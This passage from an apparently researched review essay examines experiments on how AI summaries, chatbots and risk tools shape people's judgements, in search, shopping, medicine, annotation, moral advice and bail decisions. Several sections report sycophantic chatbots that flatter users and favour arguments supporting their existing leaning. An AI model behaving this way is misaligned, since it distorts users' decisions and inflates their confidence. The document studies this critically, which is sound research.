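| Attitude | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Own intentions | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Policy view | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

The two groups were given the same evidence, but their attitudes ended up about half a standard deviation apart. The average person who saw a benefit summary was more favourable than about 70% of those who saw a harm summary. The summaries added no facts, and people who had one spent about as long on the page as people who didn't. Readers probably used the summaries as a shortcut through the twelve results.

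Only the harm summaries significantly changed intentions and policy views. However, the difference between the effects of harm and benefit summaries was not itself significant, so the result does not show that harms persuade people better than benefits. Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic, and of people who generally trusted AI.

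Xu and colleagues asked participants for their opinions right after a few minutes of reading, so the shift may not have lasted. Participants also couldn't open the search results, whereas someone with a real decision to make might have read further. The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment can't show how slanted real search summaries are.

### Where the summary appears

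Half of the summaries in that experiment appeared at the top of the page and half in the middle. Moving a harm summary to the top worsened attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations. Moving a benefit summary there had no significant effect, and position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that order mattered much more. They asked 278 people whether they would buy a camera, a dog lead, a baby's changing table and some bin bags for a friend. Participants first read the seller's description. Some then read an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews, while others read the four reviews first. All participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

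The researchers took real summaries from Amazon and reversed the judgements in them, so that a camera with fast autofocus became one with slow autofocus. The positive and negative versions therefore covered the same features. The paper's statistical model implies these average shifts in attitude towards the summary, in points on the scale:

| | Summary before the reviews | Summary after the reviews |
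|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |

A negative summary shifted people's judgements more than twice as much when they read it before the reviews as when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar effect whether people read them first or second. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

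Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of order to anchoring, but part of it may be good sense. A summary adds less once people have read some of the reviews, whereas the reviews contain details that the summary lacks. In the half of cases where the summary and the reviews contradicted each other, 46% of people didn't change their attitude after reading the summary, compared with 23% after reading the reviews. That seems reasonable, since a summary that contradicts the reviews it is supposed to summarise is probably wrong. Negative summaries may have had a larger effect because a product's rating had little room to rise if the seller's description had already earned it four points out of five.

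The two experiments probably had different results because of what people could see when they gave their opinions. In the shopping experiment, people who saw the summary first had to rate the product before they saw any reviews. In the search page experiment, people could read everything before answering. Putting a summary at the top of a page should therefore matter most for people who read no further.

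### How often models change the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models introduce a slant when nobody asks for one. They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases on average, ranging across models from 14.5% to 34.5% for the product reviews and from 21.9% to 26.2% for the interviews.

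Few of these changes were reversals. A positive text became negative in summary, or the other way round, in less than 1% of interviews and between 1.6% and 4.0% of reviews. The models usually moved a text to or from neutral. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so an enthusiastic customer came across as only satisfied. With interviews, the models sometimes made negative conversations sound neutral or neutral ones sound negative.

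Even 21.86% may be an overestimate, because a labelling error in either text can look like a change of tone. However, three labels can't show when a summary keeps the tone but drops the most important finding. The models were small or are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Alessa and colleagues also checked for omission, by measuring whether each summary was more similar to the beginning of the text than to the middle. By their threshold, about 6% of summaries leaned towards the beginning. This can be harmless, since people often put their main point first, but a summary of a patient's notes could leave out a decisive test result that came halfway through. As one remedy, they had the model summarise the beginning, middle and end separately, at equal length, and then join the three parts.

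Nobody read these summaries before making a decision, so the study measured how often the tone changed but not how the changes affected people. A shift from positive to neutral would probably have less effect than the deliberately one-sided summaries in the search experiment.

### An instruction or a description

An aid's wording can also determine whether it tells someone what to do or only describes the case. The best-known experiment on this predates today's chatbots. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might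 turn violent.

The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. People who worked without an AI showed no significant bias by race or religion. The others saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model. Using only 2,000 short example sentences, the researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Another version treated the groups alike.

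Some participants saw the model's output as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw it as a flag marking the call for risk of violence. With the biased model's instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With the biased model's flags, neither difference was significant.

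The next table shows how much the model's output raised the odds of calling the police. A ratio of 1 means the output had no influence. If 40% of people would have called the police anyway, a ratio of 2.8 would raise that to 65%.

| | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
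| Others | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough room to correct the model's mistakes. Clinicians' results fit this, because they gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags and none to the biased model's. But the difference between the two results (1.57 and 0.87) is of borderline statistical significance, judging by the published margins of error. The other participants ignored both models' flags. Flags protected them from a bad model by making the aid almost irrelevant to their decisions, so they would also have gained little from a good model.

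The evidence that wording reduced discrimination is also stronger for religion than for race. The racial gap was significant with instructions and not with flags, but the two gaps don't clearly differ.

The two versions differed in content as well as wording. When the model's output pointed to medical help, the first version recommended it and the second displayed nothing. A flag also leaves the user to decide what to do about a risk of violence, so the comparison is partly between a recommendation and a piece of evidence.

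No direct replication seems to have appeared since. The closest later study, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, supports the finding that biased models can mislead clinicians. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants judged the causes of patients' breathing failure and were 73% accurate without AI help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a biased model lowered their accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. The study varied the explanations but did not compare an instruction with a description.

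*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision aids, argues that systems that only describe a case can still favour certain goals. In the crisis-line experiment, the aid flagged a risk of violence. Flagging a risk of suicide would have been just as descriptive, but might have led more people to send medical help.

### What agreement is worth

The slant discussed so far has been the same for every user. A sycophantic chatbot's slant depends on what the user already thinks, so its users often hear that they are right.

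In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence. A recorded voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one. People changed their answer 45.7% of the time when the voice disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence, while disagreement hardly changed it on average. A warm, human-sounding voice had no more effect than a flat, mechanical one.

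The paper calls this confirmation bias, but participants changed their diagnosis almost half the time when contradicted, so they weren't strongly attached to their first idea. The average confidence after disagreement also combines people who switched with people who didn't, so it may hide changes in both groups. The rise in confidence after agreement is easier to interpret, because the voice's agreement was no evidence that the participant was right. The researchers had scripted the voice to agree in half the cases.

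An adviser's agreement should count for less the more often the adviser agrees with wrong answers. Imagine a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis. An independent colleague agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. The colleague's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should make her 86% sure. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 85% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and should make her 63% sure. If she gives the chatbot's agreement as much weight as the colleague's, she will be far too confident.

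### Thirty decisions with a chatbot on your side

A chatbot also gives reasons, some of which may be new to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that this is why their chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together despite its flattery. They recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, people chose how much of $3 to give a stranger, when the gift would double but had a 10% chance of getting lost. In others, they forecast a company's earnings, priced two bags of coffee, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

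Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. For about a third of their decisions, they then chose without help. For another third, they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer ones. For the rest, the chatbot was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each chat opened with a message, which participants could edit, describing the decision and their leaning.

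The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, without a chatbot, the average choices of people with opposite leanings differed by 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot shrank this gap by 0.22, with each side moving about 0.1 towards the other. The more sycophantic version shrank it by only 0.03, which could be chance.

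The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the decrease was significant in ten of them. The coffee task was the only one where the gap widened by an almost significant amount. Neither the results for moral decisions nor those for subjective decisions differed significantly from the rest.

Three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices, which exaggerate the effect. Someone who leans towards "yes" and would choose it anyway can only switch to "no", so even random changes of mind bring the two sides together. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's stated certainty, the overall reduction fell from 0.22 to 0.13 but remained statistically significant.

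Of the 249 researchers who answered the survey, 82% predicted the chatbot would push people apart, and 10% predicted it would bring them together at least as much as it did. About 85% correctly predicted it would be sycophantic, but most of the researchers wrongly assumed that people's decisions would follow its slant. Only six predicted both that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy itself would work against this.

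The content of the conversations seems to have mattered more than their tone. The share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how far people's judgements moved than the chatbot's agreement was, and flattery was the weakest predictor. People who had misunderstood the task at first converged more than others, as one would expect if they had more to learn, but the difference was not significant.

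The more sycophantic version raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did. It also seems to have improved their accuracy less, although not every analysis found a significant difference in accuracy. This is another reason not to treat people's certainty as evidence that the chatbot improved their subjective decisions.

### When a slanted answer helps

The same slanted answer can improve one person's judgement and worsen another's. Suppose a chatbot tells two doctors that the old man smoked, that the shadow has grown and that it contains calcium. It leaves out the tuberculosis, so two of its three findings favour a tumour. With all four findings, the chance of a tumour is 50%.

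One doctor already knew about the smoking and the growth, and was 92% sure of a tumour. Only the calcium is new to her, and it lowers her odds from 12:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Her colleague knew none of the findings and started at 50%. He multiplies even odds by 3, 4 and 1/4 for the three findings, and also reaches 75%. The same answer has moved her towards 50% and him away from it.

The participants in the 30-task experiment were more like the first doctor, since they already knew some reasons for their leaning. The people reading search results already had all the evidence on the page. A summary added no new evidence, so any change in their views came from its emphasis.

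The first doctor's estimate improves only if she doesn't count her own reasons twice. If she treats the chatbot's mention of the smoking and the growth as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by 12 again and, even after allowing for the calcium, reaches 36 to 1, or 97%. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment seemed to make a similar mistake with an AI that had read the same images. A doctor could easily do the same when a chatbot repeats her own reasons in fluent paragraphs.

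Whether the calcium improved her judgement also depends on what the chatbot left out. It left out the tuberculosis, which would have moved her further in the same direction. If it had instead left out a biopsy that confirmed a tumour, the calcium would have moved her away from the truth.

### Why other experiments found harm

Several other experiments found that sycophancy distorts people's views, or found little change either way. Myra Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments on quarrels appeared in *Science* in 2026, found harm. Steve Rathje and colleagues studied politics, and Sun and Wang studied self-driving cars. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the three roughly as follows, and their own result is in the last row:

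| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic chatbot with one designed not to be | Willingness to repair a quarrel | Lower with the sycophantic chatbot |
| Rathje and colleagues | Standard, sycophantic and anti-sycophantic chatbots | Attitudes on four political issues | No effect of standard models; the others sometimes shifted attitudes |
| Sun and Wang | Views before and after a conversation | Attitudes to self-driving cars, and trust in AI | Attitudes mostly unchanged; agreement without flattery raised trust |
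| Conlon and Schwardmann | Chatbot with no chatbot | Choices in 30 tasks | Opposite sides moved closer together |

Much of the disagreement comes from which groups the experiments compare. In the 30-task experiment, people who used the more sycophantic chatbot ended up about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who used the ordinary one. If the experiment had lacked a no-chatbot group, the researchers would have reported that sycophancy polarises people, much as Cheng and colleagues reported that it makes people less willing to mend a quarrel. Both experiments suggest that a less sycophantic chatbot is better than a more sycophantic one.

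The strength of the slant also differed. Cheng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, so it was unlikely to bring up what the other person might say.

The subject may matter as well. Someone deciding how to split $3 with a stranger has little to defend, and the task description gives the chatbot all the relevant facts. In a quarrel, the user chooses which facts to reveal and has a reason to want to be in the right. In a polarised political debate, she may have heard most of the arguments already. That could explain why standard models had no effect on political attitudes: neither the chatbot's support nor its objections told people much that was new. (Some assistants might also adapt their position to a user's politics or identity, which raises separate problems.)

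Finally, the researchers measured different things. When money depends on a choice, people have a reason to use what they have learned. Someone who says "I should apologise" risks nothing by saying it and may not do it. Neither measure is clearly better for questions without clear answers, because a person's opinion of her own conduct may be what matters, and paying her can't make it more accurate.

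Conlon and Schwardmann also cite work by Batista and Griffiths suggesting that AI can strengthen confirmation bias in a classic puzzle. People try to discover the rule behind a series of numbers such as 2, 4, 6. They often guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up in twos", and test only examples that fit it. An AI that supplies more examples that fit their guess doesn't help, because they can find their mistake only by trying an example that breaks their rule.

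### Whether a warning label helps

If the slant does harm, the simplest remedy is to tell people about it, and recent legislative proposals include warning labels for chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels in a study of 2,610 people, who each discussed one of their own quarrels with a sycophantic chatbot. Three groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second added that it might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

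The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two longer labels lowered both people's trust in the chatbot and their sense of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. However, no label significantly reduced people's belief that they had been in the right or made them more willing to repair the quarrel.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between what people think of the AI and how much it influences them. The evidence for the gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first result is significant, but the two are almost the same size. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth having. For willingness to repair the quarrel, their results rule out an improvement that large from the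 strongest label, but not from the label that warned only about agreement. The experiment also had no group that used an unbiased chatbot or no chatbot at all, so it can't show how much influence there was for the labels to remove.

Even on the most hopeful reading, the labels had a very small effect. One reason may be that a warning doesn't supply the missing evidence. A woman who reads that her chatbot may take her side can discount its agreement, but she still doesn't know what her sister would say about the quarrel. The researchers suggest that people may also believe the warning but assume it applies to others, or that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling none of the labels reduced. By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings about how often an aid makes mistakes can help in a simulated diagnosis task.

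The paper proposes changing the chatbot instead, so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before giving an opinion, but the experiment didn't test either change. The evidence on showing people arguments for both sides is mixed, but someone asking about a quarrel would at least have something to consider besides her own account.

### Choosing evidence well

Leaving evidence out can also improve decisions, because people have limited time and attention. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted someone's income or whether an offender would be arrested again. To help them, they had an AI's recommendation and a language model's analyses of individual facts about the case. Showing them all the analyses did not significantly change their accuracy, but using an algorithm to choose which ones to show led to better decisions. The algorithm could select an analysis that contradicted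 the AI's recommendation, such as one about a person's low level of education when the AI had predicted a high income.

The algorithm chose analyses to steer people towards a target decision. This is useful if the designers can test the targets against known outcomes, as they can with income. On a question of values, the same method would steer people towards whatever answer the designers preferred. Every analysis could be accurate, and users would have no easy way to tell that they had been steered.

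A selection is safest when the reader can check it. An aid that shows five findings out of twenty could also show how many it left out, how it chose the five, and which omitted finding counts most strongly against the answer the five suggest. In the old man's case, a doctor shown the smoking and the growth would then also learn about the calcium, and her estimate would be 75% instead of 92%.

Someone using an ordinary chatbot can partly correct for one-sided answers on their own. In the 30-task experiment, the chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to include a given argument if that argument supported the leaning in the user's message. A woman considering surgery for her father could ask once as if she favoured it, and again in a new conversation as if she opposed it. The two answers together should cover more of the arguments than either one would. Both will still leave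 out personal facts she hasn't mentioned, such as her father's lifelong dread of hospitals.

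## What happens when no answer can be checked

Most of the experiments so far had an answer key of some kind. Without one, researchers can still measure whether advice changes people's judgements, but it is much harder to establish whether the advice helps them. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between the chatbot's effects on objective and subjective tasks, so advice probably changes people's judgements on both.

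### Labels that drift towards the model

Annotation means sorting texts into categories, many of which leave room for disagreement. If someone recalls her pastor talking her into getting vaccinated, one annotator might label the reason "civic organisations" and another "family and friends".

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 online workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations held in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, and chose whichever of 20 labels applied. Five people read each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the screen.

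A majority of unaided readers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When readers could see the suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. This was enough to change what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Unaided majorities applied the label "basing decisions on data" to only 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. When readers saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, the count was 19, and the label tied for second place.

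Readers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds unaided, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They became more confident in their answers, and more of them felt they understood the community's concerns.

These results don't show that the labels got worse. A reader who has to consider 20 labels may overlook one that fits, and a suggestion could remind her of it. Or she may accept any label that isn't plainly wrong. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding decoys to the suggestions, using plausible labels that neither GPT-4 nor the unaided readers had chosen. If readers accepted the decoys too, the suggestions must do more than remind them of labels they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists, or people who know the community, might resist suggestions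 more than online workers did.

### Marking a model against its own suggestions

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with labels from people. If those people saw the model's suggestions first, the test is circular.

Such tests commonly use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. In its basic form, it is twice the number of items that both the model and the people labelled, divided by the total number of labels from the two. Suppose a model and a group of unaided readers each apply a label to 30 excerpts, with 12 excerpts in common. The score is 2 × 12 / 60 = 0.4. If the readers then see the model's suggestions, accept 24 of them and add 6 excerpts of their own, the score rises to 2 × 24 / 60 = 0.8, although the model's labels have not changed.

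Schroeder and colleagues found an increase of almost this size. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average when measured against the answers of unaided readers, and 0.79 against those of readers who had seen its suggestions. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79. A developer who saw only the 0.79 would think that people had checked the model and largely approved of it.

Researchers usually take agreement between readers as a sign that labels are reliable, but it is weaker evidence when the readers have all seen the same suggestion than when they reached the same answer separately. All five readers agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

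If a hospital's radiologists write their reports with an AI aid on the screen, and the hospital later uses those reports to test the aid, the aid's measured accuracy will rise even if it reads X-rays no better. The hospital can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of images for radiologists to read without the aid.

The workers who labelled without AI help often disagreed with one another, so part of the gap between GPT-4 and their majority may be due to chance. Comparing a second unaided panel with the first would show how much, because it would indicate how closely any careful reader could be expected to match the first panel's majority.

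### Advice on moral questions

People who ask for moral advice can judge an answer by who gave it, how reliable the adviser has been, or how good the reasons are. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested all three with everyday dilemmas. In the first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much. In the second, neither a model's past performance nor its perceived trustworthiness affected how persuasive it was.

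In the third study, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, obviously absurd reasons or none at all. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply as it comes and defer to it if it seems good enough. They think this is a poor way to take moral advice, because people who defer may not come to understand the question better, as they might by following a reason.

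A more charitable reading is that participants who saw only a recommendation may have thought of the reasons themselves, since the reasons for keeping a promise or telling a friend the truth are familiar. Researchers could check by giving people a similar dilemma later, without advice. Those who had understood a reason should apply it when it fits and drop it when it doesn't. Participants may also have been sensible to ignore the model's past performance, since it isn't obvious what a good record on moral questions would look like.

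Reasons seemed to matter more in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a classic experiment on group pressure. Its 165 participants included a group who answered alone. The others considered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some heard six actors, posing as fellow participants on a video call, all give the same answer. Others heard a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. Some of those who heard the AI also heard it give a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

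By the researchers' measure, the AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that didn't, and not significantly less than the group of actors did. Some of the agreement with the actors was only public. In that group, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with under 3% in either AI group. People who followed the AI apparently agreed with it in private too.

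The size and even the direction of the AI's influence are hard to establish. Venerina and colleagues took their reference answers from people who had answered alone, but counted closeness to those answers as conformity, although one would expect conformity to move people away from them. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the scripted answers favoured sacrificing one person to save more. Each group had about 40 people, so the lack of a significant difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons doesn't show that their effects were equal. The experiment is better evidence that brief reasons changed people's answers than that an AI is as influential as a crowd.

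People also choose which advisers to consult. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. For a participant who put her family above achievement, the replies would run roughly like this:

| Recommendation | Reason | What matches her values |
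|---|---|---|
| Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | Recommendation and reason |
| Keep the family time | You will be free for a bigger job later | Recommendation only |
| Take the promotion | The money will help you care for your children | Reason only |

In 40% of their choices, participants asked the adviser that matched only their reasons. They chose it about ten percentage points more often than the one that matched only their expected decision, and eight points more often than the one that matched both. It seems people don't always look for an adviser who will recommend what they already planned to do. But the researchers inferred each person's expected decision from the questionnaire, so some participants who valued family most may have wanted the promotion all along.

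When participants imagined giving the advisers a job, their preferences moved towards the adviser that matched both. The share of choices for no adviser rose from 12% for consulting an adviser to 38% for letting one act on their behalf. The experiment shows which advisers people would like to ask, but these may not be the ones whose advice would change their minds or do them good.

### A rubric in place of a right answer

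Doctors who agree on a diagnosis can still reasonably choose different treatments. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre lump in the lung. A patient who is unlikely to come back for follow-up may need a biopsy at once, while one who doesn't have long to live may be better off with repeated scans.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) is the final report of a trial that randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 alongside their normal reference tools or the normal tools alone. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to five written cases, which revealed new information in stages.

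The cases had no single right answer, so the researchers used rubrics, lists of points that a good answer could include, to score the doctors' answers. A panel of two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team refined each case's rubric over several rounds. Graders then scored the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in.

In one case, a woman of 72 is recovering from gallbladder surgery when her heart develops an irregular rhythm for two hours. This raises her risk of a stroke, and drugs that prevent clots would lower it but could make her bleed. These are the points for the question of whether to start them, from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*:

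| What the answer includes | Points |
|---|---|
| Yes, start the drugs | 2 |
| The patient's preferences or tolerance of risk | 2 |
| A standard score for stroke risk | 2 |
| Up to three other factors, such as bleeding risk or the length of the episodes | 3 |

The rubric gives seven of its nine points for naming the factors the panel considered relevant and two for recommending the drugs, even without a reason. It therefore mainly measures whether a doctor thought of those factors, but a doctor who preferred to wait would still lose two points for disagreeing with the panel.

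A language model can score well on such a rubric without making a decision. GPT-4's published sample answer calls a definite recommendation "challenging", but lists stroke risk, bleeding risk, and the length and frequency of the episodes. This answer should earn about 5 points. Its next answer says the woman has stage II kidney disease, which the case never mentions, but graders only gave points for good statements and didn't deduct any for false ones.

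Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43% on average and doctors without it scored 36%, a difference of 6.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. GPT-4 alone scored 44%. Goh and colleagues explain in their preprint that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail, because no one is expected to mention everything on the scoring list.

Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and longer answers tended to earn more points. Adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points, and adjusting for time as well cut it to 3.3. These adjustments may remove too much, because a doctor who considers more factors will write more. But the researchers found little difference in possible harm. They rated the risk as severe in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. GPT-4 seems to have made the answers more complete without making them noticeably safer.

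These trials don't establish that language models help more with treatment than with diagnosis. The earlier trial led by Goh found a gain of only 2 points on diagnostic cases, but its margin of error ran from −4 to 8 points, which includes the 6.5-point gain on treatment cases, so the two gains may not differ. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) also cautions that the tasks, the available information, the scoring or the way doctors used the model could explain any difference.

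### Outcomes that exist for only some people

Bail hearings are a clear case of the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which people have an outcome to check.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. An aid called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which also reflects how much risk the county will tolerate.

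*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field experiment to give a judge such information in randomly selected cases. Between 2017 and 2019, the case number determined whether the judge saw the assessment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The aid recommended cash bail in about 36% of them, and the judge demanded it in about 25%, whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, by 5.6 percentage points.

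To find out whether the judge's decisions improved, the researchers needed to know how each person would behave on a signature bond. They could see this in the records only for people who got one. People who can't pay cash bail stay in jail and have no opportunity to miss a court date. Those who pay go free, but may behave differently because they have money at stake.

Measuring a judge's accuracy only by the people released on signature bonds would be misleading. Suppose a judge demanded cash from everyone except the safest few. Hardly any of those few would reoffend, so the judge would look very accurate no matter how many harmless people were in jail.

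Imai (2024), in slides also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, shows how randomisation gets round part of the problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, with these invented results:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 605 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 135 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both groups, because chance decided who went into which. Without the aid, the judge demanded cash unnecessarily from N − 600 people, and with it from N − 605. The aid therefore prevented 5 unnecessary demands for cash, whatever N is. It also prevented 15 new crimes after release, so the judge made 20 fewer mistakes in all. (This assumes that the people under arrest don't know whether the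 judge saw the assessment, since knowing might change how they behave.)

The method gives the difference between the groups but not the total number of mistakes in either. If N is 700, the aid cut unnecessary demands for cash from 100 to 95. If N is 800, it cut them from 200 to 195.

In the experiment, the aid did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the recommendation. They could calculate only a range, because no group of cases was decided that way, but for missed court dates and violent crime the recommendation did clearly worse than the judge. It tended to recommend cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. Meehl and Dawes would have expected the formula to do better than the judge, although they were thinking of formulas that predict an outcome, and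 this recommendation also had a tolerance for risk built in.

These comparisons treat unnecessary cash bail and a crime after release as equally bad. Imai also varies their relative weight, and the judge is preferable to the aid when unnecessary cash bail counts heavily.

A hospital could use the same method for patients like the 84-year-old man, many of whom never have a biopsy, by showing doctors the aid's figure for a random half of them. Both halves should have about the same number of tumours, so if doctors with the aid found ten more, they must have missed about ten fewer. The hospital would still have to judge whether finding those ten tumours justified the extra biopsies, which may be the harder question for frail patients.

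### What can stand in for an answer key

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* notes that there are many validated ways to assess diagnostic reasoning, but comparatively little research on how to assess reasoning about treatment. Researchers who have no answer key must use a substitute, and each of the usual ones leaves something out.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it cannot show |
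|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Whether an aid moves people towards the specialists' view | Whether the specialists share a mistake, or whose values should count |
| Scoring rubric | Whether an answer covers what experts consider relevant | Whether the person weighed those things well |
| Later outcomes | What happened after the decision | What would have happened after a different one |
| Self-rated confidence | How sure people feel | Whether they have good reason to |
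| Consistency | That something is wrong when like cases get different answers | Which answer is wrong, or whether a consistent answer is right |
| Diversity of answers | Whether an aid narrows the range of views in a group | Whether the views that disappeared were worth keeping |

Self-rated confidence is a weak substitute for checking answers, since people can be confident in wrong answers they have just accepted. They may also not notice that the aid influenced them. Venerina and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues, in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had affected them. Comparing the decisions of people with and without the aid measures its influence better than asking them about it.

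A single later outcome is little evidence of whether a decision was good. If the old man has surgery and dies, the operation may still have been a reasonable choice, given what he and his doctors knew. Outcomes are informative across many patients, but only about the parts of the decision they measure. Records can show how many men like him were alive after two years, but not whether those years were worth what the men went through to get them, which some of the men could judge for themselves.

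A loss of diversity is also hard to interpret. An ethics committee that would have split three to two might agree after all five members read the same chatbot's summary. The summary may have contained a decisive fact, or it may have left out the minority's best argument. The committee could find out more by recording its members' views and reasons before anyone reads the summary. If the two who changed their minds can point to something new that answers their original reasons, the agreement deserves more weight.

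Unlike the other measures, consistency can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation when she reads its survival rate but advises against it when she reads the equivalent death rate. Either at least one of her answers is wrong, or the choice is so close that the wording tipped it. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a chatbot.

### The same question from different users

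OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules and tests for how their assistants handle contested questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, in force in July 2026. The Model Spec's section on political topics has the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. In a separate post from November 2025, it scored its own and competing models on how evenly they treat opposing political sides and how often they refuse to answer.

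Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post states how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. The companies' tests don't cover this either. OpenAI uses about 500 questions worded with different slants, and Anthropic uses paired questions that ask for opposing positions, but in both tests the model answers a single message from someone it knows nothing about.

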